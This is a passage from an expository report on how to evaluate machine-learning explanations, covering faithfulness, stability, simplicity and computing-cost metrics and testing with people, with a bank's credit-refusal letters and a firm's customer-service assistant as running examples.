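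Picard and colleagues also proved that the problem exists even for linear models, which are fully transparent. Suppose a score is 2 × (first feature) + 1 × (second feature), and an applicant has the values 1 and 5. If the tester replaces values with zero, removing the first feature lowers the score by 2 and removing the second lowers it by 5, so the second ranks as more important. If the tester instead adds random noise of the same size to either feature, the first moves the score twice as far, so the first ranks as more important. Attribution methods that multiply a feature's weight by its value are optimal under the first procedure, and methods that use the weight alone are optimal under the second.

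A good replacement removes the information and leaves a plausible input. None of the common replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information produced stranger images. They propose generating a replacement image for each model, designed to activate none of the features in one of its last layers. This improved the compromise between the two goals, but it requires access to the model's internals.

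Some attribution methods for text concentrate importance on a few words, while others spread it over the whole message. If the tester removes words in proportion to their importance, the two kinds leave different amounts of text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that such tests can unfairly penalise a method for the amount it leaves, and corrects for the expected loss of information before comparing methods. Without that correction, a firm comparing two ways of highlighting the important words in a customer's message might measure only how many words each one highlights.

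### Removing features and retraining

One way to deal with unfamiliar inputs is to train a new model on them. In remove-and-retrain, which *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* introduced in 2018, the tester ranks the features of every input, removes the most important ones throughout the dataset and trains the new model on what is left. If this model is much less accurate than one trained after random removals, the ranking found informative features. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, a 2021 paper on text, suggests removing 10% of the words, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and comparing each removal with a random one of the same size.

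The procedure tests a different model from the one in use, which is a serious weakness for an organisation that has to explain particular decisions. Suppose the bank's model relies entirely on A and ignores B. After the tester removes A, the new model learns to use B and is just as accurate. The test would suggest that A was unimportant, although every refusal for debt depended on it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are removed. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021) deals with this by having the tester recalculate importance after each retraining and then remove more features. This detects B in the second round, but the explanations then describe a series of new models.

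Retraining can also mislead because the pattern of removed data can reveal the answer. If the tester blanks out income only for applicants whose income counted against them, the new model can learn that a blank means a bad risk and stay accurate without the income figures. In images, the shape of the removed area can reveal what the object is. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias in favour of blurry attribution maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment consistent with that bias. Its method did slightly worse than two rivals that produce smooth maps, but matched them once its maps were smoothed.

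The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight attribution methods at five levels of removal, with three repeats, which meant training 120 models. That was too many for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the test used a much smaller collection. The bank could probably run 120 rounds of training on a table with thirty columns, but the firm with the assistant cannot retrain the vendor's model.

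Zheng and colleagues propose a compromise that takes less compute. They continue training the model once, on inputs with randomly chosen parts missing, and then use it to test any number of explanations. The tests never remove a larger share of the input than was missing in training. Because the missing parts were chosen at random, the model couldn't learn anything about the explanations from them. The adjusted model still differs from the deployed one, but usually by less than a model trained from scratch on inputs without the parts an explanation picked out.

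### Testing the tests

A faithfulness metric should give good scores to explanations known to be good. Such explanations are hard to find, so researchers have tried several workarounds.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, used decision trees, which people can read directly. They trained one tree on 50,000 synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses on a black background, and another on similar images with textured backgrounds. They then applied four metrics to explanations taken directly from the trees, on 2,000 further images of each kind:

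| Metric | Perfect result | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The first metric correlates the attributions for sets of features with the falls in score, and the second does the same for single features. Region perturbation measures how quickly the score falls as the tester alters the most important regions. Black replacement pixels blend into a black background but stand out against a texture, so the drop in three of the metrics is consistent with the concern about unfamiliar inputs.

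The study's conclusion that the metrics are too unreliable for real use is slightly too strong. The explanations were certainly faithful in listing the pixels that the tree had checked, but they weighted each pixel by how well it had divided the training data. Those weights need not match a pixel's effect on the tree's score for one image, so a metric that compares sizes could be correct to rate the explanations lower. The drop in the metrics' scores between the two kinds of image is stronger evidence that they are unreliable, because the same procedure produced the explanations both times.

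For tables of data, the most relevant study is by Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. It covered 32 datasets and three kinds of model, including two that combine many decision trees. It compared feature ablation, KernelSHAP and LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs near the input. Among models of middling accuracy, on cases that every model got right, the average results were:

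| Explanation method | Faithfulness estimate (higher is better) | Selectivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.495 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.45 | 0.500 |
| Feature ablation | 0.91 | 0.488 |

Feature ablation scores far higher than the other two methods on the faithfulness estimate, but all three score almost the same on selectivity, a version of the deletion test. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the metrics disagree because feature ablation replaces one feature at a time and records the change, and the faithfulness estimate does nearly the same thing, so the test is largely comparing a calculation with itself. Feature ablation also assigned no importance to the debt in the example above, so a bank that chose its explanation method by the faithfulness estimate could send refusal letters that leave out the main reason.

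Zheng and colleagues tried a different approach, which was to make explanations worse on purpose. They took explanations from established methods and replaced growing shares of them with random noise, so the correct order was known in advance. They then checked whether each metric recovered that order. With the signs arranged so that 1 means the right order and −1 the reverse, these are two of their results:

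| Metric | Small photographs, removing important parts | Boiler sensor readings, removing unimportant parts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary removal | −0.81 | 0.22 |
| Remove-and-retrain | −0.99 | 0.36 |
| Their method | 0.60 | 0.86 |

When the researchers removed the important parts of the photographs, the two older metrics ranked explanations from a popular method called Grad-CAM in almost exactly the reverse of the correct order. When they removed the unimportant parts, all the metrics recovered the correct order. The boiler readings showed the opposite pattern, with near-perfect results for removing the important parts. A metric that works on one kind of data may therefore fail on another, so a bank cannot treat results on photographs as evidence about credit applications. The bank could easily repeat the experiment on its own model by adding noise to its explanations and checking whether its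 chosen metric ranks the noisier ones as worse.

Diagnosticity is how often a metric scores a faithful explanation higher than an unfaithful one. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this check to explanations in words. It edits language models so that researchers have better grounds for knowing which reason a model relied on.

Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different metrics and reporting where they disagree. They cite earlier work in which the method that came first on one metric often came last on another. Reporting the disagreement at least makes it harder to secretly pick a favourable metric. This is a risk because, as Seth and Sankarapu (2025) warn in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, many metrics have settings that an organisation can adjust until its explanations score well. But a bank with three conflicting figures still has to decide which one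 to rely on.

### Three choices in every test

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, offer a way to make that decision. They describe each test that alters inputs and leaves the model fixed as a combination of three choices. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester sets against the original. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good response from the model. The aggregation turns the individual assessments into one number. For the tests in this section, the choices look like this:

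| Test | Comparisons | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Selected features alone | Score should stay high | None needed |
| Comprehensiveness | Everything except the selected features | Score should fall | None needed |
| Deletion | Top-ranked features removed, step by step | Score should fall | Average over steps |
| Insertion | Top-ranked features restored, step by step | Score should be high | Average over steps |
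| Infidelity | Random perturbations | Predicted and observed change should match | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features removed | Attributions paired with observed changes | Correlation |

To show how much these choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues built a model with four features and compared three explanations of the same output. One explanation was best on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. Adding a feature never lowered the model's score, so odd behaviour by the model cannot account for the disagreement between the metrics.

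Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the tests usually measure different things, rather than the same thing with different accuracy. An explanation is faithful if it makes a true claim about the model, but a list of features doesn't specify the claim. Listing feature A could mean that the model needed A, or that A was enough. Comprehensiveness tests the first claim, and sufficiency tests the second. Someone therefore has to work out what the explanation means to its reader before choosing a test. To do this, they suggest looking at the explanation's form and what it is meant to explain, the rules that govern it, and the purposes it serves.

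The argument is convincing for the conflict between A and C, where both tests correctly measured different things. It is less helpful for unfamiliar inputs. If a score falls because an altered application makes no sense, the result is misleading regardless of what the explanation is meant to show. Shanklin and colleagues accept that some choices, including the replacement value, may be partly a matter of measurement error. Their framework also excludes remove-and-retrain because that procedure changes the model.

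### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

Shanklin and colleagues applied the framework to a method that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo had proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The bank later filed a patent application for it. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the method, which compares the refused applicant with a single reference applicant whom the bank would have accepted. It divides the difference between their scores among the features, or among groups of related features such as several measures of credit history. The notice then gives the features or groups with the largest shares.

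The calculation, called Baseline Shapley, is easy to follow with two factors. Let D stand for the refused applicant's values, A for the accepted applicant's values and f for the model's score. The share of the first factor is

½[f(D₁, D₂) − f(A₁, D₂)] + ½[f(D₁, A₂) − f(A₁, A₂)].

The first bracket is the effect of changing the first factor while the second factor stays at the refused applicant's value. The other bracket is the effect of the same change with the second factor at the accepted applicant's value. If the factors do not interact, the brackets are equal. The score here is the log-odds of default, a rescaled probability, and credit models often add up the factors' effects on this scale.

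Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the largest shares is equivalent to a faithfulness test. The test replaces many different groups of the applicant's factors with the reference values. A letter does well if the score tends to fall further when the replaced group contains more of the letter's reasons. The comparisons are the replaced groups, with weights taken from the Shapley formula, and the aggregation is a correlation. This test ranks all letters of a given length exactly as the bank's procedure does, so anyone who accepts the procedure has in effect accepted the three choices behind the test.

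Nair and colleagues allow any accepted applicant to serve as the reference applicant. They discuss very strong applicants, typical ones, and the point at which this particular applicant would just have been accepted. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the setting justifies a reference tied to the approval standard, preferably close to the cut-off. The letter explains why the bank refused the applicant rather than accepting her, and it should help her see where she fell short. Comparing her with an outstanding applicant could direct her to a factor on which she was already good enough. Nair and colleagues' illustration instead uses a favourable applicant at the 75th percentile on every feature.

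The rules only partly support this conclusion, since the commentary on Regulation B accepts a comparison with all applicants as readily as one at the cut-off. The purpose of the letter supports it more strongly. Nair and colleagues point out that a reference at the cut-off has practical drawbacks, because the bank estimates the cut-off's position from data and a reference that differs for each applicant is harder to explain to customers.

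Shanklin and colleagues found no such justification for how the procedure divides joint effects. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a letter limited to two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either factor in the letter. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

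Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. When either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, as with A and B, the two records of one debt, correcting only one changes nothing, so the letter would list neither. Splitting the effect avoids counting it twice, and looking at single corrections helps applicants find errors, but the regulation does not establish which should take priority. Before sending a letter, the bank could at least check whether correcting any unlisted factor would have reversed the refusal.

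Shanklin and colleagues left the justification of the assessment rule and the aggregation to future work. Choosing a group also does not settle what to write in the letter. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a group for revolving credit, such as credit cards. A large share for this group does not show whether the problem was a high balance, a low limit or heavy use of the limit, and the applicant would respond differently to each.

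### Access and model calls

Once an organisation has an explanation, whose own computing cost is a separate matter, most of these tests are cheap. The table gives the number of times a tester must run the model to check one explanation of a decision based on thirty features:

| Test | Runs of the model | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2 | Scores for altered inputs |
| Comprehensiveness | 2 | Scores for altered inputs |
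| Deletion or insertion curve | 31 each | Scores for altered inputs |
| Infidelity, with 100 perturbations | 101 | Scores for altered inputs |
| Remove-and-retrain | A full test set for each newly trained model | Training data and the means to train |
| One round of extra training | Depends on the number of random removals | Training data and the means to adjust the model |

If the tester draws replacement values at random, each extra draw adds more runs on altered inputs. With one altered input per test, checking 1,000 refusals for sufficiency and comprehensiveness takes 3,000 runs, because both tests use the same original score. Infidelity would take 101,000 runs. A model built from decision trees can usually complete either number quickly on an ordinary computer. Choosing and justifying the reference applicant is harder for the bank than running the tests.

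The firm with the assistant can't run these tests directly, because they all need a numerical score, such as the probability of the original answer, and the vendor's interface returns only text. The firm can estimate that probability by sending the same message many times and counting how often the original answer comes back. With 50 repeats, the estimate could still be off by about 14 percentage points. A deletion curve for a 400-word message, removing one word at a time, would then take 401 × 50 = 20,050 paid calls for a single answer.

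Removing larger pieces is more practical. If the assistant refuses a refund and the firm believes a particular help page was the reason, the firm can send the question 50 times with the page and 50 times without it. This comprehensiveness test takes 100 calls. If the refusals largely stop without the page, the assistant probably depended on it, although they might also have stopped because the remaining instructions were unusual. If the refusals continue, another page may contain the same rule, just as B repeated the debt in A.

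## Testing the stability, simplicity and computing cost of explanations

A bank that has tested its explanations for faithfulness can then measure their stability and simplicity without involving people. Stability is whether an explanation stays the same when nothing relevant has changed, and simplicity is how few features it uses. The bank also has to know how much computation its explanations take, because that limits how many decisions it can explain. A good score for stability or simplicity doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because some very bad explanations get perfect scores.

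### Small changes to the input

Sensitivity measures how far an explanation moves when a tester changes the input slightly. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of an application, explains each one and measures its distance from the original explanation. If φ(x) is the list of attributions for the original input and x′ is an altered copy,

maximum sensitivity = the largest ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

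average sensitivity = the mean of ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖

A lower score is better, and zero is perfect. The distance ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the attributions for debt and income are 0.30 and 0.20, and a £50 change in stated income moves them to 0.26 and 0.23. The distance is √(0.04² + 0.03²) = 0.05. If 19 other small changes each move the explanation by 0.01, the average sensitivity is 0.012 and the maximum is 0.05. *DocXEval* (2026) notes that the tester must recompute the explanation for every altered copy, so this test takes 21 explanations for one applicant, one for the original and 20 for the altered copies.

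Pereira and colleagues also used 20 altered copies when they compared methods on tables of data. Among models with good predictive performance, LIME had an average sensitivity of 0.18 and KernelSHAP 1.36. But LIME was less faithful in nearly all their comparisons, so a bank that chose its method by stability would probably have got less faithful explanations. The figures are also rough, since LIME's maximum sensitivity for the same group was 0.17, below its average, which is impossible if both came from the same altered copies. Some of KernelSHAP's sensitivity may come from its own random sampling. A tester can check this by explaining the unaltered application 20 times and measuring how much the results differ.

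### Explanations that never change

A method that gave "income" as the reason for every refusal, with the same number each time, would have a sensitivity of zero. Benchmarks can favour such a method. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) examined OpenXAI, a benchmark that compares explanations with the coefficients of a logistic regression. These coefficients are the same for every applicant, so OpenXAI favours methods that return them every time. When the researchers changed an input enough to reverse the prediction, the explanations from LIME and from gradient methods stayed the same.

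An explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. If a credit model adds a penalty once debt exceeds 40% of income, an applicant at 39.9% and one at 40.1% should get different explanations, but this difference counts as a fault under maximum sensitivity. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only altered inputs that are close to the original and that the model scores nearly the same. Inputs altered with ordinary noise often fail this condition. In one of the paper's image examples, slight noise made the model misclassify about half the altered images.

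They had to train a separate image generator for each picture, which took about 46 seconds for a small one. The bank could simply alter applications at random and discard those whose risk score moved by more than, say, one percentage point. This is still imperfect, because the same score can arise for different reasons. If an altered application has less debt but one more missed payment, the score may stay the same even though the explanation should change. SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over many noisy copies of the input, was the second most stable method in Kiourti and colleagues' tests but the least faithful.

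### Testing the stability metrics

In *Meta-Evaluating Stability Measures*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tried both sensitivity metrics on two cases where they expected to know the right result. The perfect-explanation test used explanations read directly from a decision tree. The random-output test used random noise as the explanations and random numbers as the predictions.

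| Test | Expected result | Maximum sensitivity | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect explanation | 0 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Random output | 1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |

Both metrics rated pure noise as almost perfectly stable, and the study concluded that they are unreliable. It attributes these ratings to comparing only nearby inputs, but this is hard to reconcile with the formula. If each explanation is independent noise, the expected distance between two explanations is the same however close the inputs are, about 141 for an image of 10,000 pixels. The software may have divided the distance by a large number or reused the same noise. The formula also has no upper limit, so a score of 1 does not mean complete instability.

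The perfect-explanation test is also weak because a constant explanation would pass it, even though a correct explanation should change whenever an altered image takes a different path through the tree. A bank can still use the idea behind the random-output test by first running random explanations through its own software to learn what an unstable result looks like on that scale. Later studies have built such random references into their methods.

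### Repeated runs on the same applicant

Many explanation methods sample at random, so repeated runs can give different reasons for the same model's decision about the same applicant. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values. In an example from German credit data, one run attributed a refusal mainly to the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration, while another attributed it mainly to savings, checking account status and credit history. The model made the same prediction both times, with high confidence.

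The runs differed mainly in their background data, the 100 past applicants whose values the software used in place of missing features. The researchers compared the top of each ranking with a measure based on Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of three with two features in common score 2/4 = 0.5, and the two lists above score 0. They found widespread disagreement across four datasets and several kinds of model. The distance used in sensitivity metrics often understated this disagreement, because a small change in importance scores can reorder features whose scores are close.

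Suppose the true attributions of two features are 0.10 and 0.09, and sampling gives each an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.01. A run will put them in the wrong order about 24% of the time, and two runs will order them differently about 36% of the time. Four times as many samples would halve the standard deviation, and two runs would then order them differently about 15% of the time.

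Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, got more reassuring results. They explained each of 50 cases 50 times, on four datasets, and measured how much the spreads of attribution values for different features overlapped. They call an explanation k-stable if its top k features are all clearly separated from each other. On two of the datasets, SHAP gave nearly identical results every time, and it was generally more stable than LIME. They seem to have kept the background data fixed, whereas Hwang and colleagues redrew it for each run, which probably explains much of the difference.

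The bank could fix its background data and random seed so that every rerun gives the same reasons. An auditor will want this, but it only hides the disagreement, since an equally reasonable set of past applicants might have produced different reasons. The bank should try several sets before fixing one. If its refusal letters give four reasons, it should look for explanations that are at least 5-stable, because otherwise the fifth feature might belong in the letter.

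### Retrained models

Retraining a model can also change the reasons it produces. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit-card accounts, with the same settings but different random seeds. The models performed almost equally well, with the probability of giving a defaulter a higher risk score than a non-defaulter ranging from 0.774 to 0.781. But SHAP ranked some features more consistently than others, depending on their importance, so a single stability figure for the whole model may not apply to each reason in a letter.

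Correlations between full feature rankings can hide disagreement about the most important features. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), rankings from different kinds of model correlated at 0.83 to 0.98, largely because most of the 47 features barely mattered in any of the models. The top-five lists had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.44, or about three features in common. When the same kind of model was retrained with different random seeds, the similarity was 0.80 and 0.76 for two tree-based models and 0.38 for a neural network.

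Such disagreement may reflect a real difference between the models, because two equally accurate models can rely on different features. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes a way to check this. If the explanations attribute one model's decisions to debt and the other's to income, the tester alters each feature in the inputs to both models. The first model should react more to debt and the second more to income. If they do, the explanations are probably right, but the bank still has a problem, because the reasons it gives applicants depend on which model training happened to produce.

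### The randomisation check

Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting at least one of two sanity checks that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. In the first, the tester explains a prediction, replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers, and explains the prediction again. If the explanation barely changes, it does not depend on what the model learned. A method that only traced the outlines of objects in photographs would fail this check, even if its pictures looked convincing.

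In the other check, the tester shuffles the correct answers in the training data, trains a new model on them and compares its explanations with the original model's. This suits the bank better, because decision trees don't have weights to scramble in the same way. If the bank shuffles which borrowers defaulted, the new model can't learn any real connection between debt and default, so its explanations should look very different. The firm with the customer-service assistant can't do either check, because it has no access to the vendor's weights or training.

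Passing this check is weak evidence, so the check is useful mainly for ruling methods out. Random noise passes because it changes every time, although simply rerunning the method would show that it is random.

### Simplicity

The simplest measure counts the features an explanation uses. This works when the explanation is a short list of reasons, but SHAP often gives dozens of features at least a tiny attribution, so other metrics measure how concentrated the importance is. Munoz, da Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics*, find the smallest share of features that carries 80% of the total importance. On US crime data, a model made of many decision trees needed about 9% of its features and a neural network about 49%. They also measure how far the importance departs from an even spread. Most of the team worked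 for Holistic AI, a vendor in this field.

Pereira and colleagues use entropy. If p is each feature's share of the total importance,

entropy = −Σ p ln p, and lower is simpler.

The entropy of the feature importances is 0 when one feature has all the importance, 0.69 when two features share it equally, and 3.40 when thirty do. The maximum rises with the number of features, so entropies from models with different numbers of features are not directly comparable.

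The result also depends on how the bank groups its features. In the earlier example, two records of the same debt had Shapley values of 0.325 each and a missed payment had 0.20, which gives an entropy of 1.08. If the bank treats the two records as one feature, the values become 0.625 and 0.225, and the entropy falls to 0.58 even though the model is the same.

A simple explanation can be wrong because the method has missed something. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, feature ablation gave much simpler explanations than KernelSHAP. In one group, the average entropy was 2.6 for feature ablation, equivalent to sharing the importance equally among about 13 features, and 5.2 for KernelSHAP, equivalent to about 185 features. But feature ablation gave no importance to the debt in the earlier example.

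A short explanation can also be wrong because the model uses many features. If the four largest attributions account for 45% of the total importance, a letter with four reasons leaves out the other 55%. The bank should record the percentage that each letter covers, even if applicants find the short version easier to understand.

### The cost of Shapley values

To compute exact Shapley values by brute force, the software needs the model's output for every subset of features. Each feature is either in or out, so 20 features have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 subsets, and the bank's 30 features have about 1.07 billion. With 100 background applicants, the software has to run the model up to 100 times for each subset.

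Algorithms for decision trees avoid most of this work. An applicant's path through a tree six levels deep depends on at most six features, so the software can work through the ends of the paths, called leaves, rather than every subset of all thirty features. For one such algorithm, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) gives a running time proportional to

mTL + nTLD + TL × 3ᴰ × D,

where m is the number of background applicants, n the number of decisions to explain, T the number of trees, L the leaves per tree and D the depth. For 10,000 decisions, 100 background applicants and 300 trees with 64 leaves and six levels, that is about 1.2 billion elementary steps, leaving out constant factors. Going through every subset could take about 107 billion runs of the model for a single applicant.

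*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (2026) describes two common versions of SHAP for trees. Background SHAP uses values from past applicants. Path-dependent SHAP uses statistics, stored in each tree during training, on how the training cases split at each question. It is faster and more widely used, but it can explain two trees differently even when they always give the same output. The reasons in a letter could then depend on how the training software happened to arrange the questions, so they could be wrong even though they are repeatable.

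For other models, software usually samples subsets of the features. KernelSHAP can try about a thousand subsets instead of a billion, but it is still slow. In one of Hwang and colleagues' tests, 9,000 explanations took about 24 hours on a graphics processor, or 9.6 seconds each. That dataset had only ten features, so the limit of 1,024 already covered every subset, and raising it would not have made the runs agree. A larger background sample can help, but using ten times as many past applicants requires roughly ten times as many runs of the model.

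### Rule of Thumb

Rawal and colleagues published a much faster method, called Rule of Thumb, in August 2026. It asks how much knowing a feature's value helps someone predict the system's output. The software takes logged inputs and outputs, hides features at random, and fits one simple model to predict the output from whatever remains:

predicted output = F(G + the sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) over the known features)

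Here G is a starting value when nothing is known, fⱼ(xⱼ) is the importance of feature j having the value xⱼ, and F converts the total into a probability. After fitting this model once, the software can explain any decision by calculating fⱼ for each feature, without running the original system again.

The largest speed test involved explaining a language model's predictions of Indian court appeals on a laptop without a graphics processor. The first explanation took 1,160 seconds and each later one took less than 0.1 milliseconds, while SHAP averaged 1,320 seconds per explanation. For a logistic regression on home-equity loan data, 7,896 explanations took 0.8 seconds, compared with 522 seconds for SHAP. These comparisons are mostly with general-purpose SHAP on models other than trees, so the bank would probably see a much smaller speedup.

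The evidence on accuracy is more mixed. In the court test, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77 for agreement with passages that law students had marked as important, against 0.74 for SHAP and 0.62 for LIME (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the students were explaining the judgment, not the model, so this test doesn't measure faithfulness. Another test is more convincing because the researchers knew the true reason for the models' decisions. They used models that decided by race or gender but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that SHAP and LIME generate. In each of ten experiments, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first more than 89% of the time, while SHAP and LIME almost never did so more than 5% of the time.

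However, a feature can predict a decision without influencing it. If the credit model uses only one of two matching debt records, the unused record still predicts the model's output, so Rule of Thumb will give that record some importance. A US lender therefore can't safely use this result in a refusal letter. The method also gives a particular debt figure the same importance for every applicant who has it, so it can't show that a short credit history matters only when combined with heavy borrowing.

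### Which decisions to explain

An organisation can explain every decision, a random sample, or only those that people contest. With invented numbers of cases and Hwang and colleagues' 9.6 seconds per explanation, the costs for a year of refusals would be:

| Policy | Explanations | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| All 60,000 refusals, one run | 60,000 | 160 hours |
| All 60,000 refusals, five runs | 300,000 | 800 hours |
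| Random sample of 2,000, five runs | 10,000 | 27 hours |
| 300 contested refusals, 50 runs | 15,000 | 40 hours |

Explaining every refusal lets the bank give reasons in every refusal letter and notice when the pattern of reasons changes. A tree-specific algorithm can explain them all without much computation, so the bank has little reason to explain only some. It can run the checks that need more computation on a random sample. If 10% of 2,000 sampled refusals have unstable reasons, the true share is probably between about 9% and 11%, though a sample that size can easily miss a fault that affects one applicant in 5,000.

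A bank that explains only contested decisions can spend more time on each one, but people who complain are not typical of those refused, so it learns little about the other refusals. It also has to keep each application, the exact model version and the background data. Otherwise, it may explain a decision using a model that didn't make it.

The firm with the assistant could run its 100-call test of a help page only on contested answers and a few random ones. For the rest, it could fit Rule of Thumb to its logs of customers' messages and the assistant's refund decisions, which needs no further calls to the vendor. Staff could use the results to spot odd patterns, such as refusals that go with a particular phrase, but shouldn't present them to customers as the assistant's reasons.

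## Testing explanations with the people who use them

A refused applicant may misunderstand an explanation even if it is faithful, stable and short, so the bank has to test it with people. It can ask what they think of the explanation, check what they learned from it, or measure whether they make better decisions with it. The cost rises in roughly that order, and results from the cheaper tests often don't predict results from the more expensive ones.

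*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divided evaluations into three kinds that researchers still use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do their real task, as when loan officers decide applications. In human-grounded evaluation, people who may have no expertise do a simplified version of the task. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a formal stand-in for quality, such as a computed metric. The paper recommends this third kind mainly for types of model already validated in tests with people.

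Most researchers seem not to test their explanations with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 128, or 0.7%, had tested a method with humans. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered only titles and abstracts and looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study". The paper also cites an older survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had tested with users. Even if the search missed nine out of ten studies with humans, the share would be only 7%.

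An organisation has five main options, from cheapest to dearest:

| Measure | Who takes part | What the tester records | Claim the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | A few specialists who did not build the system | Answers to a checklist | The explanation has no obvious faults |
| Satisfaction ratings | Users who have worked with the explanation | Agreement with statements, usually from 1 to 5 | Users like it and feel they understand |
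| Comprehension questions | Users, or people like them | Share of correct answers | Readers took in particular facts |
| Predicting the model | Users, or people like them | Share of the model's outputs they predict correctly | They learned how the model behaves on such cases |
| Decision quality | The intended users, on real or realistic cases | Correct decisions with and without the explanation | The explanation improves decisions of this kind |

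### Checklists and satisfaction ratings

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) provides instruments for the two measures that take the least effort. Independent judges use a goodness checklist to assess qualities such as clarity and precision, without seeing anyone use the explanation. Users complete a satisfaction scale after working with the system, rating statements on points such as whether the explanation has enough detail. The questions are very similar, but the answers may differ. For example, a senior credit officer may find a refusal letter clear when applicants do not.

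The same framework also covers the user's mental model (how they think the system works), their trust in the system, and how well person and system perform together. Hoffman and colleagues suppose that good explanations satisfy users and give them a better mental model, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If this were reliably true, the bank would only need to collect ratings.

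The evidence behind the satisfaction scale is thin. At a meeting of researchers in the field, 35 people judged which statements belonged on it. Eight volunteers then used it to rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 43 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few raters the difference did not reach the usual standard for statistical significance. The bad explanations also contained deliberate errors and irrelevant details. The bank would want the scale to distinguish between two competent drafts of a letter, which is much harder.

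Many researchers use weaker questions than these. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers simply asked people whether the method was explainable or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen did not report how many people took part.

### Comprehension and prediction

After showing someone a refusal letter, the bank could ask comprehension questions that have right answers, such as which fact counted most against the applicant or whether a higher income would have helped. In *Explainability in Focus*, the report of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, Stumpf, Teso and Daly recommend measuring perceived and actual understanding together. If participants also rate their confidence in each answer, the tester can identify those who are confidently wrong. The report advises analysing each question separately, because questions differ in difficulty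 and a total score can hide this.

Participants in the seminar also discussed why so many studies measure explanations badly. Researchers use different names for the same property, lack agreed measures for effects on people, and rarely repeat each other's studies. One participant had counted nearly 250 proposed properties across 160 publications. Studies can also go wrong because "understanding" can mean understanding the explanation, the output or the model. An applicant may understand the sentence "your debt is too high" without knowing what level of debt would be acceptable, or what other factors the model uses.

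Prediction tasks measure understanding of the model more directly. In forward simulation, participants see a new application with its explanation and predict the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and work out what change to the application would reverse it. Both tasks require people to study the explanation, which a loan officer with forty applications to review may not do.

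Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the choice of task matters when evaluating explanations. They showed people photographs of meals and used a simulated AI that judged whether each meal's fat content exceeded a given percentage. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, people made the judgment themselves with the AI's advice. Some explanations showed four similar meals, and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

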